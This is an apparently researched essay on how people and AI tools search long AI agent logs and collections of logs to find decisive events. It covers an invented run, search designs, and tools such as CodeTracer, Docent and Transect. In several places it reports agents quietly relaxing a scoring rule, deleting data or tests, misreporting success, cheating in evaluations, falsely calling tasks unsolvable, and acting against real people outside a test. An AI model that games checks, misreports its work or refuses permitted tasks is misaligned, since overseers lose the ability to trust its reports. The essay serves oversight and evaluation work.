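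The second premise has better support, because people seldom become suspicious of a gap. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches. When branches were missing, participants should have put more weight on causes the diagram didn't list, but they were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". A follow-up experiment, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), traced much of the error to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A summary that lists four tidy stages of work is likely to have a similar effect, although estimating why a car won't start is a different task from reviewing someone's work.

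Even so, the premise is too strong, because reviewers can become suspicious for reasons other than the summary. The reviewer of the invented run also has the original request, which specifies 540 questions and exact match. They may find 84% surprising because they know similar models score around 75%, or they may notice an odd detail in the answer to a harmless question. They can also inspect the product itself, such as the cart in the pizza order.

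The third premise is true of only some events. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* found that agents often mention a fact too vaguely instead of omitting it. For example, "cleaned the data" doesn't convey the deletion, but it gives the reviewer something to ask about. The objection applies fully only to events that the summary doesn't mention even vaguely.

So we should expect reviewers to ask about a decisive event less often than they need to, and least often when the summary omits it. This is still a serious problem, because better search only helps once someone asks a question.

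### Ways to prompt a question

The simplest answer to the objection is a standing list of questions that reviewers ask about every run, whether or not they suspect a problem. How many items did the request name, and how many reached the result? Did the test for success change during the run? What did the agent delete or overwrite? The first would expose the 40 missing questions, and the second would expose the new scoring rule. Yang and colleagues' result supports this approach, since the model that checked agents' reports caught far more false claims when its instructions covered the known patterns of misreporting. But such a list can only cover what someone has already seen go wrong, so reviewers have to keep revising it, as they do with the rubrics that models apply to large collections of logs.

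An assistant could also propose questions after reading the log. This challenges the second premise, because the prompt no longer comes from the summary. Shapira, Pasunuru and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Query-Assisted Summarization via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built such a feature for news articles. After every exchange, their system suggests new queries about subtopics that the user hasn't explored yet. Together with a new method for writing the answers, this exposed significantly more of the important content than their earlier system did, and users were no less satisfied.

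The suggestion model was trained on generic reference summaries, so it would tend to suggest main topics. For the invented run, a similar system might offer "accuracy by question type" before "rows removed". An assistant for logs would need to look for conflicts with the request, irreversible commands and numbers that don't add up. Its suggestions would still be guesses about what the reviewer needs, which is also the weakness of a fixed summary. But a bad suggestion takes up only one line, and the reviewer can skip it and ask something else.

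The display could also show rejected options. For example, a summary might say "Scoring: similar answers count as right. Alternative: exact match." Seeing exact match listed could remind the reviewer that they had asked for it. Blair and Maron's lawyers showed that people recognise things far more reliably than they recall them. This kind of display would also help with a problem Suh and colleagues raise about *Atlas*, that someone returning to a finished run must first learn which decisions deserve attention. It works less well when the log contains no sign that the agent considered alternatives. Step 240 contains only a command, so software would have to infer that keeping the incomplete records was an option.

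Finally, the reviewer can read raw passages chosen at random. Random selection doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what matters, and Blair and Maron used it to expose the gap that their lawyers couldn't see. A small sample will probably miss a single rare event, though. In the invented log, a random 15 of the 300 steps would include step 240 only 5% of the time and, at the average step length, would take about 45 minutes to read.

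Blair and Maron had the same difficulty because less than 2% of the collection was relevant to most requests, so they sampled from the more promising parts. A reviewer could likewise sample only the commands that change or delete files. If there are 30 such commands, a random sample of 15 has a 50% chance of including any particular one. Random samples are most useful across many runs, where they can show what share of problems the reviewer's questions miss.

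### An illustration: the chance of catching one event

The objection and the replies to it can go into one formula. Take a single decisive event, and suppose that the reviewer either learns of it from the summary or asks a question that brings it up:

Chance of detection = s·r + (1 − s)·c·q·f·r

Here s is the chance that the summary states the event, and r is the chance that the reviewer then recognises its importance. If the summary doesn't state the event, c is the chance that some cue makes the reviewer suspicious, q the chance that they then ask the right question, and f the chance that the search finds the event. The first term is the chance of catching the event from a fixed summary alone, and the second is the chance added by asking questions.

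Let s = 0.1, r = 0.8, c = 0.3, q = 0.6 and f = 0.8, all invented values. The summary alone gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Questions add 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.10, for a total of about 0.18. Each row below changes only what is listed in it.

| Case | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Fixed summary only | 0.08 |
| Summary and questions | 0.18 |
| Search as poor as the lawyers' (f = 0.2) | 0.11 |
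| Perfect search (f = 1) | 0.21 |
| Right question every time (q = 1) | 0.25 |
| Twice as many cues (c = 0.6) | 0.29 |
| Perfect search and the right question every time | 0.30 |
| A standing question covers the event (c = 1, q = 1) | 0.66 |

Asking questions more than doubles the chance of catching the event, but it still goes unnoticed four times out of five. Raising the search's success rate from 80% to 100% would add less than three percentage points, while doubling how often a cue appears, from 30% to 60%, would add about ten. Doubling c, q or f would have the same effect in the formula, but the search already succeeds too often to improve by that much. If the search were as weak as the lawyers', there would be good reason to work on it first.

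The last row shows why standing questions are appealing, but it applies only to events that the list anticipates. If the list covers 40% of decisive events and the reviewer depends on cues for the rest, the overall chance is about 0.37. Questioning adds most when the summary is poor. With a better summary (s = 0.55, roughly the score of readers who had all the agent's reports), the summary alone gives 0.44 and questions raise this only to 0.49.

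Real reviews will depart from the formula in at least two ways. The formula treats the chances as independent, but an event the agent described in unusual words may be hard both to ask about and to find. It also assumes that a failed search leaves the reviewer no worse off. The lawyers' searches failed most of the time, yet they signed statements that they were satisfied.

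## How an assistant searches the raw log

When a question and the log use different words, an assistant can search several times, using the results of each search to choose the next.

### One question, step by step

Suppose the reviewer of the invented run asks, "Did the scoring method change?" The assistant can search the log for words, open entries and save them. It might proceed like this:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Result |
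|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Decides to compare the rule in the request with the rule behind the final score | Two things to look for |
| Choose a query | Searches for "scoring method" | No entries |
| Reword it | Opens the request and searches for a phrase from it, "exact match" | The request, a script called evaluate.py that the agent wrote at step 38, and an edit to that script at step 212 |
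| Read the hits | Opens step 212 and the steps on either side | The new rule accepts similar answers; the old one had rejected "12 kilometres" at step 211 |
| Save passages | Keeps the request and steps 38, 211 and 212 | Four passages to cite |
| Search again | Searches for "evaluate.py" | The agent ran the script again at step 290 and didn't edit it after step 212 |
| Stop and answer | Writes the answer with references | See below |

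The answer might read: "Yes. The request specified an exact match, and the first version of the script required one (step 38). At step 212 the agent changed the script to accept similar answers, and the final score comes from a later run (step 290)."

The first query returns nothing because "scoring method" is the reviewer's phrase, and the agent called the program a "scorer" in its only comment on the subject. Searching for "method" alone would cause more trouble than an empty result, which is at least easy to notice. Programmers use "method" for a kind of function, so the word could appear throughout the log's code.

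The second query works because its words come from the request, which the agent had to follow. The third works even better because an agent can hardly run or edit a file without naming it, so searching for the file name finds nearly everything that happened to the script. This is the berrypicking that Bates described, except that a model does the searching.

The search can also go wrong before the first query if the assistant misreads the question. If it took the question to mean "Did the agent say that it changed the method?", it would search only the agent's messages. It would find one line about a strict scorer and might answer no.

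Saving passages matters because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and some software discards earlier results after each new search. An assistant that kept step 212 but lost step 211 could report the change but not what prompted it.

Deciding when to stop searching is hardest when the answer seems to be no. A single edit is enough to show that the method changed, but to show that it didn't, the assistant has to check every place the rule could be. Even a complete list of edits to evaluate.py would miss a second script with a different rule.

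The answer above is correct but omits the 40 deleted questions. The command at step 240 doesn't contain the script's name, and the reviewer didn't ask about missing data.

### What each design can miss

Keyword search is one of four common designs. They differ mainly in what decides whether the model ever reads a given entry.

| Design | How the model gets to an entry | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
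| Whole log in context | Reads everything at once | Anything beyond the length limit, and details within a long input |
| Embedding retrieval | Software returns the passages whose numerical representations are closest to the question's | Relevant entries that rank below others with more similar wording |
| Keyword search run by a model | The model chooses words, reads the hits and tries again | Entries with none of the words it tries, or that it would have found only after it stopped |
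| Code and recursive calls | The model writes programs that filter the log or pass slices of it to other models | Entries that a filter excludes, and connections between slices |

An assistant with the whole log in context doesn't have to write a search query, so it can't get one wrong. Models did very well with the full log in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, so this design is hard to beat when the log is short enough. The invented log is too long for some models. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 272,000 tokens, which is about 28 average-length steps too few for the full 300-step log. If the software cut off the end, the model would see both changes but not the final score, and if it cut off the beginning, the model would not see the request.

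Newer models accept a million tokens, but they can still read a log poorly even when it fits. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's accuracy fell as inputs grew, and fell faster when the answer depended on more of the text. They note that leading models can reliably find one planted phrase among more than a million tokens, yet struggle at far shorter lengths when almost every line matters. A question like "Which of the agent's decisions departed from the request?" is closer to that harder case than "Did the scoring method change?", which depends on a handful of entries. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may lose less accuracy.

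### Repeated keyword search in chat histories

The most detailed test of model-run keyword search uses chat histories, not agent logs. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces REFIND, a system that leaves the chat archive unchanged and gives a model three actions: search, take a note, and finish. The model's instructions are to collect evidence without answering, try varied keywords, and save anything that might be relevant before searching again, because the earlier results then disappear. The model gets up to four rounds, and each search returns the five best matches by default. A separate call to the model then answers the question from the saved passages, arranged in chronological order.

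The search ranks messages with BM25, a standard formula that favours passages containing the query's rarer words. REFIND adds four aids for chat archives:

- Each hit comes with the two exchanges before it and the two after it.
- A message ranks higher if other messages in the same conversation also match.
- The model can limit a search to a range of dates.
- Later searches skip conversations that have already appeared in the results.

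One test question asked whether the user had visited a museum with a friend two months earlier. The first search found a museum visit with a friend, but from the wrong month, along with a recent visit with the user's father and a museum lecture in the right month that mentioned no friend. The model saved these and several other results, searched again within the right month, saved one more, and answered no. Only comparing several passages showed that the result that best matched "museum" and "friend" was misleading.

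Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether structured memory is worth building. In structured memory, a model turns the archive into summaries, trees or graphs of facts before anyone asks a question, so it has the same weakness as a fixed summary. Across 2,800 questions from six benchmarks, REFIND averaged 58.2%, while the best structured memory, a graph-based system called HippoRAG 2, averaged 53.2%. A single keyword search averaged 48.8%, the better embedding systems scored between 41% and 42%, and putting the history directly into the model's context averaged 41.1%.

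Every system used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the scores for the other systems come from the benchmark's own paper. The benchmark builds most of its long histories from documents, stories and lists of facts rather than ordinary chats. On the one set of conversations with an assistant, REFIND scored 51.3% and HippoRAG 2 scored 50.7%.

A second test used the newer GPT-5-mini on real chat questions. The short histories were about 115,000 tokens each and the long ones about 500,000.

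| Method | Short histories (50 questions) | Long histories (15 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Ordinary embedding retrieval | 80.0% | 26.7% |
| Best structured memory | 86.0% | 80.0% |
| REFIND with only one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Repeated keyword search without the four aids | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| REFIND with embeddings instead of keywords | 91.3% | 82.2% |
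| Full REFIND | 93.2% | 89.3% |

On the long histories, REFIND's scores with keywords and with embeddings differ by about one question, which is worth 6.7 points. That is too little to show that either is better. REFIND with embeddings scores 82.2%, compared with 26.7% for ordinary embedding retrieval. The two systems differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that embeddings do much better when a model can react to the results and search again.

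On the short histories, repeated searching without the four aids did worse than one search with them. The most useful aid there was the surrounding text, and removing it lowered the score by 9.2 points. A matching line often makes little sense alone, including in an agent log. The edit at step 212 shows what changed, but the reason for the change is in the output at step 211.

The other aids need more care in an agent log. A date range could become a range of steps, which would make it easy to look for edits after step 212. But skipping conversations that have already appeared could hide the rest of the log after the first hit, because a whole run might count as one conversation. Dividing the run into blocks of steps would help, but finding one edit would still hide any others in that block.

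The benchmarks also include questions like the reviewer's, in which a later fact replaces an earlier one and the system has to give the current version. REFIND got 62.7% of these right when one fact was enough, but only 8.8% when the answer required a chain of facts, which was still the best score of any system. "Which rule was in force at the end?" is the easier kind, while "Which rule and which version of the data produced the 84%?" is harder because the assistant has to follow two changing files at once. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini would probably do better on both kinds.

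### Code and recursive calls

Some questions require a judgment about every entry, and no keyword search will find all the relevant ones. A recursive language model, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The model initially receives only the text's length and a short excerpt from the beginning, and it writes code to read other parts. The software cuts long printed results so they don't fill the model's context window. The code can also call a language model on one slice after another and collect the answers.

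For the invented log, the program could extract every file edit and shell command, send each to a smaller model together with the request, and ask whether that edit or command affects how the agent scores or counts the answers. The assistant would then have a good chance of finding both step 212 and step 240 without guessing a word from either. This would take far more model calls than a few searches.

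Each slice of the log given to the model has to include the user's original request. A model that sees only steps 200 to 250 will judge a change to a scoring script to be a reasonable improvement, because the instruction it violates, to use exact match, is in the opening entry.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods, using GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the recursive calls. One set of questions required finding facts in 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. Another required labelling almost every line of a 131,000-token text and combining the labels. A third required comparing nearly all pairs of lines in a 32,000-token text. None of the test material consisted of agent logs.

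| Method | Finding facts | Labelling lines | Comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in context | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with a BM25 keyword-search tool | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Repeated summarising | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent (OpenCode) with the text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Text as a variable, code only | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Text as a variable, code and one level of recursive calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

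For finding facts, keeping the text outside the model's context mattered most. The whole collection didn't fit in the context, and an ordinary coding agent that could open a file did slightly better than the recursive system. This is encouraging for reviewers, because anyone with a coding agent can save a log to a file and ask about it.

The recursive calls mattered more when every line needed a judgment. On labelling, the model scored 56.0 with recursive calls and 36.0 with code alone, which was lower than its score from reading the text directly. Code can test whether a line contains a word but not what the line means, so without recursive calls the model relied on keyword rules. Both tests were small, with 50 questions on labelling and 20 on comparing pairs, but the gap on comparing pairs is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

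The design's results depended heavily on how the model first divided up the task. With a weaker main model, Qwen3-Coder, deeper recursion gave worse results on average because the model often wrote code with syntax errors, and the problem recurred at each level. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the number of calls can grow out of control.

context-labs' *HALO* applies this design to agent logs. Its engine reads logs from many runs, looks for recurring failures and writes a report, which a coding agent then uses to change the software around the original agent. According to context-labs, general coding agents such as Claude Code tended to fix on an error from one or a few logs and miss problems that affected the whole system. It gives no figures for that comparison.

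It does report how much agents improved on AppWorld, a test in which they use simulated apps such as Spotify and Venmo. On tasks the developers had not used to make the changes, the score rose from 37.5% to 48.2% with Gemini 3 Flash and from 62.5% to 73.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the best results over several rounds of changes, and there was no comparison with another log reader, so it's unclear how much the recursive design contributed. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* uses HALO in a similar way, to rank the next changes for a coding agent to make.

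### Systems built for agent logs

Unlike ordinary text, agent logs consist of numbered steps, each with an action and its result. Some actions change files, while others only read them. Commercial tools have begun to search such logs for the reviewer. For example, Braintrust offers a preview of a debugger that looks for likely causes of failure in a long log and cites the evidence for each. Two papers from April 2026 describe research systems of this kind in more detail.

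The first system is Agent Debugger, a framework from February 2026. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later used it to improve a coding agent automatically. Agent Debugger saves each message in the log as a separate file. A model explores the files with ordinary shell commands and scripts, so it can list them, search them for a word or open just one. The framework stores logs from repeated attempts at the same task together so the model can compare a failure with a success.

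The model writes a report on each task, and another document summarises all the reports. A second agent then drills down in the reviewer's place. It starts from the summary, opens the reports that seem relevant and can check their claims against the original messages. But its instructions are to go back to the raw logs only rarely, so a mistake in a report could easily go unnoticed.

The second agent then edits what the paper calls the harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and other software around the model. After ten rounds, the coding agent's success rate on 89 command-line tasks rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. To find out which edits mattered, Lin and colleagues added each kind to the original agent separately.

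| Version of the coding agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% |
| New memory only | 75.3% |
| New tools only | 73.0% |
| New middleware only (code that intervenes between steps) | 71.9% |
| New instructions only | 67.4% |
| All changes | 77.0% |

None of these versions removes Agent Debugger or replaces it with a simpler way of reading logs, so the gain can't be credited to the search method. The editing agent's predictions are better evidence that the reports contained something useful. Before each test, it listed the tasks it expected its changes to fix. Of these predictions, 33.7% were correct, compared with 6.5% for random guesses, and they included about half of the tasks that did improve. The agent was much worse at predicting which tasks its changes would break, with 11.8% correct compared with 5.6% for random guesses. The reports seem to have explained some past failures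 well, but the logs couldn't show what a new change would do.

The second system, *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), has a more direct test, in which a model must identify the steps that contributed to a coding agent's failure. The software converts logs from different agents to a common format, then arranges the steps in a tree. A step that changes something starts a new level below, while one that only reads or searches stays at the same level as the step before it. Each line of the tree gives a step number and a short summary.

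The full log stays on disk in a file of steps. The model reads the task and the tree, picks out a suspicious area, and then runs a command to open one step from the file. Several rules keep it from taking shortcuts:

- It can label a step as faulty only after opening that step.
- It must not write a program that labels all the steps automatically.
- It must open steps from at least three stages of the run.
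- It must keep looking after it finds the first error.

The last two rules are meant to keep the assistant from stopping too soon. In the invented run, an assistant that explained the 84% by the edit at step 212 and searched no further would miss the deletion.

Li, Yao and colleagues scored the answers against steps they had marked by hand. Two annotators independently checked a sample and agreed fairly well on which step began the failure, with a kappa of 0.73 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The score is F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the faulty steps and raises few false alarms.

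| Version | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the log directly | 16.2 | 18.8 | 16.3 |
| Basic search loop | 19.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| With a common log format | 28.1 | 29.5 | 28.4 |
| With the tree as well (full CodeTracer) | 46.6 | 48.0 | 46.1 |

By these figures, the basic loop adds 0.5 to 3 points to F1, the common format about 9 and the tree about 18. But the paper seems to calculate F1 in two ways. The scores in the first and last rows match those calculated from average precision and recall, while those in the middle rows are lower. If F1 is calculated from the averages in every row, the loop adds 5 to 7 points, the format about 7 and the tree 16 or 17. The tree still adds the most, but the loop adds more than the reported scores suggest.

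A separate breakdown is harder to reconcile with the table, which implies that CodeTracer leads the basic loop by about 27 points overall. In the breakdown, the lead is only 1.2 points on short runs and 5.1 on long ones.

Even the full system, using GPT-5, found only 51.5% of the faulty steps, and only 45.0% of the steps it flagged were faulty. But the task was demanding, because the model had to find every faulty step without a question to narrow the search.

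The tree would suit the invented run well. It would put steps 212 and 240 on new levels because both change files, and it would make the routine reading and searching less prominent. But the model chooses which steps to open partly from their one-line summaries, so "Cleans the results file" could hide the deletion from the model just as it would from a human reader.

### When the reviewer doesn't know the log's words

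Embedding retrieval is meant to help people who don't know the right words to search for. Passages with similar meanings should have similar numerical representations, so a question about excluded data could retrieve a command that deletes records. But *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) shows that shared words can outweigh similarity in meaning.

The test used 336 logs of agents doing simulated household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Each of the 118 queries was a task instruction, and the software had to find a log of the same kind of task. The table shows how often the top result was a match for each of three embedding models, under three definitions of a match.

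| What counts as a match | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of task, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same kind of task, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same kind of task, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

The two larger models chose the right kind of task about 75% of the time when the object didn't matter. When a match had to involve a different object, they did about as well as chance. When the receptacle (the place where the agent puts the object) also had to differ, all three models scored below chance.

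The low scores show that the models tended strongly to rank logs with the same nouns first, but not that they failed to recognise the task. Logs with the same object stayed in the collection, and the stricter definitions counted them as misses. By subtraction, Qwen's top result was the right kind of task with the same object 57.6% of the time, which for most purposes would be the best possible answer. To test whether the models could recognise the procedure without matching nouns, Rashid and Kellis would have had to remove those logs from the collection.

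The same study includes a test with mathematics problems that is closer to a reviewer's position, because the query and its target express the same thing in different words. When the rewording was heavy, the right problem never came first among 117,088. It reached the top ten 55.4% of the time with one embedding model and 21.0% with the other. The test was deliberately difficult, because the collection also held problems worded almost like the query but with different mathematics.

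A log can contain such decoys by accident. Suppose the reviewer asks, "Was any data excluded?" The invented log may have dozens of entries about loading, checking and saving data. Any of them could rank above the command at step 240, which mentions records and an empty field but neither "data" nor "excluded". A reviewer who sees five passages about data but no mention of an exclusion may reasonably but wrongly conclude that no data was excluded.

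Search works better when a model reads more than the top result. Rashid and Kellis gave language models the ten top-ranked household logs and asked them to pick the best match. The models closed 43% to 76% of the gap between the original ranking and the best result possible with those ten. This works only if the right log is among the ten.

The reviewer can also choose words that the agent is likely to have used, such as phrases from the request, file names and numbers. For example, "What happened to the 540 questions?" includes a number that appears in the output at step 240. Asking for every command that changed or deleted a file doesn't depend on the agent's wording.

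Finally, the assistant can show the queries it tried. Li, Zhang and colleagues chose keyword search partly because it shows the model which words matched and which didn't. A reviewer can use the same information. If the assistant searched only for "excluded" before reporting that the agent excluded no data, the reviewer should reword the question and ask again.

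## Putting one question to thousands of logs

People who test agents usually have many logs to check. Suppose a team has 1,000 runs like the invented one, each ending in an accuracy figure, and wants to know how many of those figures to trust. An assistant could answer "Did the scoring method change?" for every run, but its answers would depend on how it interpreted "change" each time. It might count a corrected typo as a change in one run, but ignore a switch away from exact match in another because the agent had mentioned the switch.

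The team has to turn the question into a test that means the same thing for every log before it can count anything. Such a test might read, "After it first produced a score, did the agent change the rule for a right answer in a way that could raise the score? Answer yes or no and cite the step." The answer for the whole collection is then a frequency, such as 3% of runs, with examples that a reviewer can open. Rewording the question also takes more work, because the team has to apply the new test to all 1,000 logs to keep the counts comparable.

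The alternative is to read a sample by hand, which works for common behaviours but not for rare ones. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, someone who reads 50 random logs has a 61% chance of missing it entirely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, ran into this problem when looking for agents that cheat in evaluations. It warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and recommends using AI tools to review the logs. CAISI also contributed to the guide by Dubois and colleagues, which describes a two-stage search for rare cases. For instance, software could flag every run in which the agent used the internet, and people would then read only those runs to check whether the agent had looked up the answer.

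### From a broad question to a scanner

Dubois and colleagues use the word "scanner" for any automated check that looks for a pattern in logs, whether by matching words or by using a language model. Their worked example began with low scores on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. They wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked as intended. They couldn't answer that directly with a scanner, so they narrowed the question in stages.

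| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Broad question | Did the evaluation work as intended? |
| Question after reading some logs | Did agents fail because they refused to do the task? |
| Signs to look for | Phrases such as "I'm not able to"; drifting into some other activity |
| Labels | No refusal; partial (refuses but makes progress); indirect (avoids the task without saying so); critical (never attempts it) |
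| Later revision | Indirect refusal now includes giving up and claiming that the task is unsolvable |

They ran the scanner in Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built with the company Meridian Labs. Scout sends each log to a model along with the question, then shows the model's label and explanation with links to the messages it cites. In Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the developers suggest trying a new scanner on 10 logs, then 20, before running it on all the logs. In early trials in the Cybench example, the scanner's model sometimes continued the hacking task it was reading instead of grading it, until the researchers made its role clearer in the prompt.

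To check the scanner's labels, one of the researchers labelled a validation set by hand, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. On 400 logs, the scanner had an F1 of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused, and it chose the correct label of the four 99.0% of the time. The guide gives the scanner's model as GPT-5 in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next, so it isn't clear which model produced these scores.

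While reviewing the results, the researchers noticed that some agents had abandoned a task and called it unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include these cases and ran the scanner on the same validation set again. A new set would have been a stricter test, because they had revised the definition in response to these logs. The revision also shows that classifying refusals takes judgment. An agent that calls a solvable task unsolvable may be avoiding it or may be mistaken, and the refusal rate for the same logs depends on whether the definition counts such cases.

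An accurate scanner can still give a misleading frequency when the behaviour is rare. Scout's main validation figure is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity (the share of logs without the behaviour that the scanner leaves unflagged). Suppose 30 of the team's 1,000 runs have a relaxed scoring rule, and the scanner has a recall of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Its balanced accuracy is 93.5%, but it flags 27 of the 30 real cases and about 29 of the other 970 runs. More than half of its flags are therefore wrong, and the team would estimate the rate at 5.6% instead of 3%.

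A team that knows both error rates can correct for this:

True rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (5.6 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 3%. The error rates are hard to measure. A random quarter of the 1,000 logs would contain only seven or eight real cases, too few for a good estimate of recall. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise choosing a validation set that covers every label and includes logs the scanner didn't flag, because otherwise nobody sees the cases it misses. The team then has to weight each group by its real size. Dubois and colleagues list the right size for the validation set as an open question.

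### Docent, from query to report

Transluce launched Docent in March 2025 and now offers it as a public alpha. To use it, the reviewer tells a coding agent such as Claude Code what they want to know, and the agent writes a short program called an analysis plan. Transluce chose this design because coding agents can misread data or pick examples that suit a story, and a reader of the final answer wouldn't notice (*Introducing Analysis Plans*, 2026).

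A plan has two kinds of step. Query steps select and group records in a version of SQL, the standard database language. Reading steps send each row of the resulting table to a language model with a prompt. In an example from Transluce's documentation, a table of 100 transcripts leads to 100 readings. Another query then gathers the 100 answers into a single row, so that one more reading can sort them by cause. The reviewer can inspect and approve each prompt before the model runs, or tell the coding agent to skip the approval. Docent saves the results of steps that haven't changed, so a follow-up question may only require a new step at the end.

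Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) works through a real case. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. On its public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex, and the gap was 11.4 points when Transluce ran the test itself. The investigation took less than an hour:

1. A query found the tasks on which one model had failed and the other had succeeded.
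2. A language model compared each failed run with a successful run on the same task, more than 100 pairs in all, and wrote a paragraph on the cause of each failure.
3. A further reading looked for patterns in these paragraphs. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file. GPT-5.1 Codex tended to run out of time during long jobs, such as cracking a password.
4. Another query checked this explanation against the recorded data. GPT-5.1 Codex had timed out in 49% of runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%.

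On the tasks where neither model timed out, GPT-5.1 Codex led by 7 points. This check is persuasive because it relies on recorded timeouts, not on a model's reading of the logs. However, excluding every task with a timeout removes many of the longest ones, so the result can't show that GPT-5.1 Codex would have finished those with more time. Transluce says only that timeouts are the probable cause. Rerunning the test with a longer time limit would settle whether they are.

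Most behaviours, unlike timeouts, have no data field of their own, so the reviewer has to define them in a rubric. Docent has tools for refining rubrics. Transluce describes this as turning a fuzzy idea such as "cheating" into a detailed decision procedure that a model can apply reliably. Human labels on particular runs can guide this refinement. For the relaxed scoring rule, the procedure might be to find the rule in the request, find the rule used for the final score, and flag the run if the two differ and the user never agreed to the change.

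In a demonstration by Transluce, a model read 200 successful runs from the programming benchmark SWE-rebench and scored each from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. Transluce found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes. Scores like these help a reviewer decide which runs to read first, but calculating a rate of cheating from them requires choosing a cut-off.

The measured rate of misreporting can depend heavily on how it is defined. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. In one, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. Yang and colleagues found a much higher rate, 37.2%, for reports with any false or unsupported claim. Both studies drew on the SWE-chat collection, though Zhang added Transluce's own sessions. Much of the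 gap probably arises because Zhang counted severe cases while Yang and colleagues counted any false or unsupported claim, so anyone who quotes either figure needs to include its definition.

Docent's finished report cites the runs behind each claim, but Transluce points out that a step can cite only its direct inputs. If the last step received 100 summaries, it can't cite the messages they describe, and the reviewer has to go back through the plan to reach the logs.

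### What evaluators found in their own archives

AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from October 2025, covers 6,390 agent logs from nine models attempting 71 hacking tasks, an average of ten attempts per model on each task. AISI wanted to know whether the pass rates reflected the models' actual abilities.

In some cases they didn't. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Suppose an agent solves 35% of its attempts and a filter stops another 30%. It then solved half of the attempts it was able to finish, so the pass rate may say as much about the filter as about the agent's skill. (It says less if the filter mostly stopped attempts that would have failed anyway.)

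Several agents also gave up on difficult tasks, and around 30% of their messages said in effect that the task couldn't be solved with the information provided. This is a share of messages, not attempts, so an agent that repeats itself can raise the figure without giving up more often. AISI had told the agents to call a tool on every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time. Software can count tool calls without using a model to interpret the logs.

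Sometimes the question comes from an incident. In July 2026, agents in an AISI hacking test acted against real people outside the test environment. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. At an hour per transcript, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to read them all. Also in July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This shows that the problem is widespread across evaluations, but not how often agents cheated in each one, because an evaluation counts whether cheating occurred in one run or in hundreds.

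### From a timeline down to single messages

A single run can be so long that it needs the same treatment as a collection of logs. AISI's *Transect* (2026), dated 7 October, introduces an open-source package, built on Inspect Scout, for such runs. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it in a paper of the same name. In their example, a Claude Opus 4.7 agent had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the agent delegated to subagents.

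The evaluator first writes a configuration for a family of similar evaluations, which lists and defines activities such as forming hypotheses, debugging and writing up. Software then extracts recorded facts, such as token use, messages from the human operator and the launch of each subagent. Separately, a language model gives one activity label to each of the main agent's 580 outputs. Transect puts these facts and labels on one timeline and links each label and event to its place in the log.

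This timeline begins with a long stretch of operational work and many messages from the operator. A reviewer who opens the outputs from that stretch will see that the agent was sorting out its permissions and tools. The reviewer can find this stretch without knowing any of the log's words, because its unusual pattern stands out on the timeline. Evaluators can reuse the configuration for the next run and combine the resulting tables to compare runs.

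The timeline can also point to something missing. The model labelled only two of the 580 outputs as forming hypotheses, compared with 56 as reflecting, while reviewing and writing up the paper used about three-quarters of the new tokens. The agent may have had few ideas, or the scanner may have missed them, because it gives each output a single label and a hypothesis can come up in passing while the agent does something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. The labels also cover only the main agent's outputs, so they wouldn't show a hypothesis that only a subagent formed. A reviewer could look for missed hypotheses in the 56 outputs labelled as reflecting.

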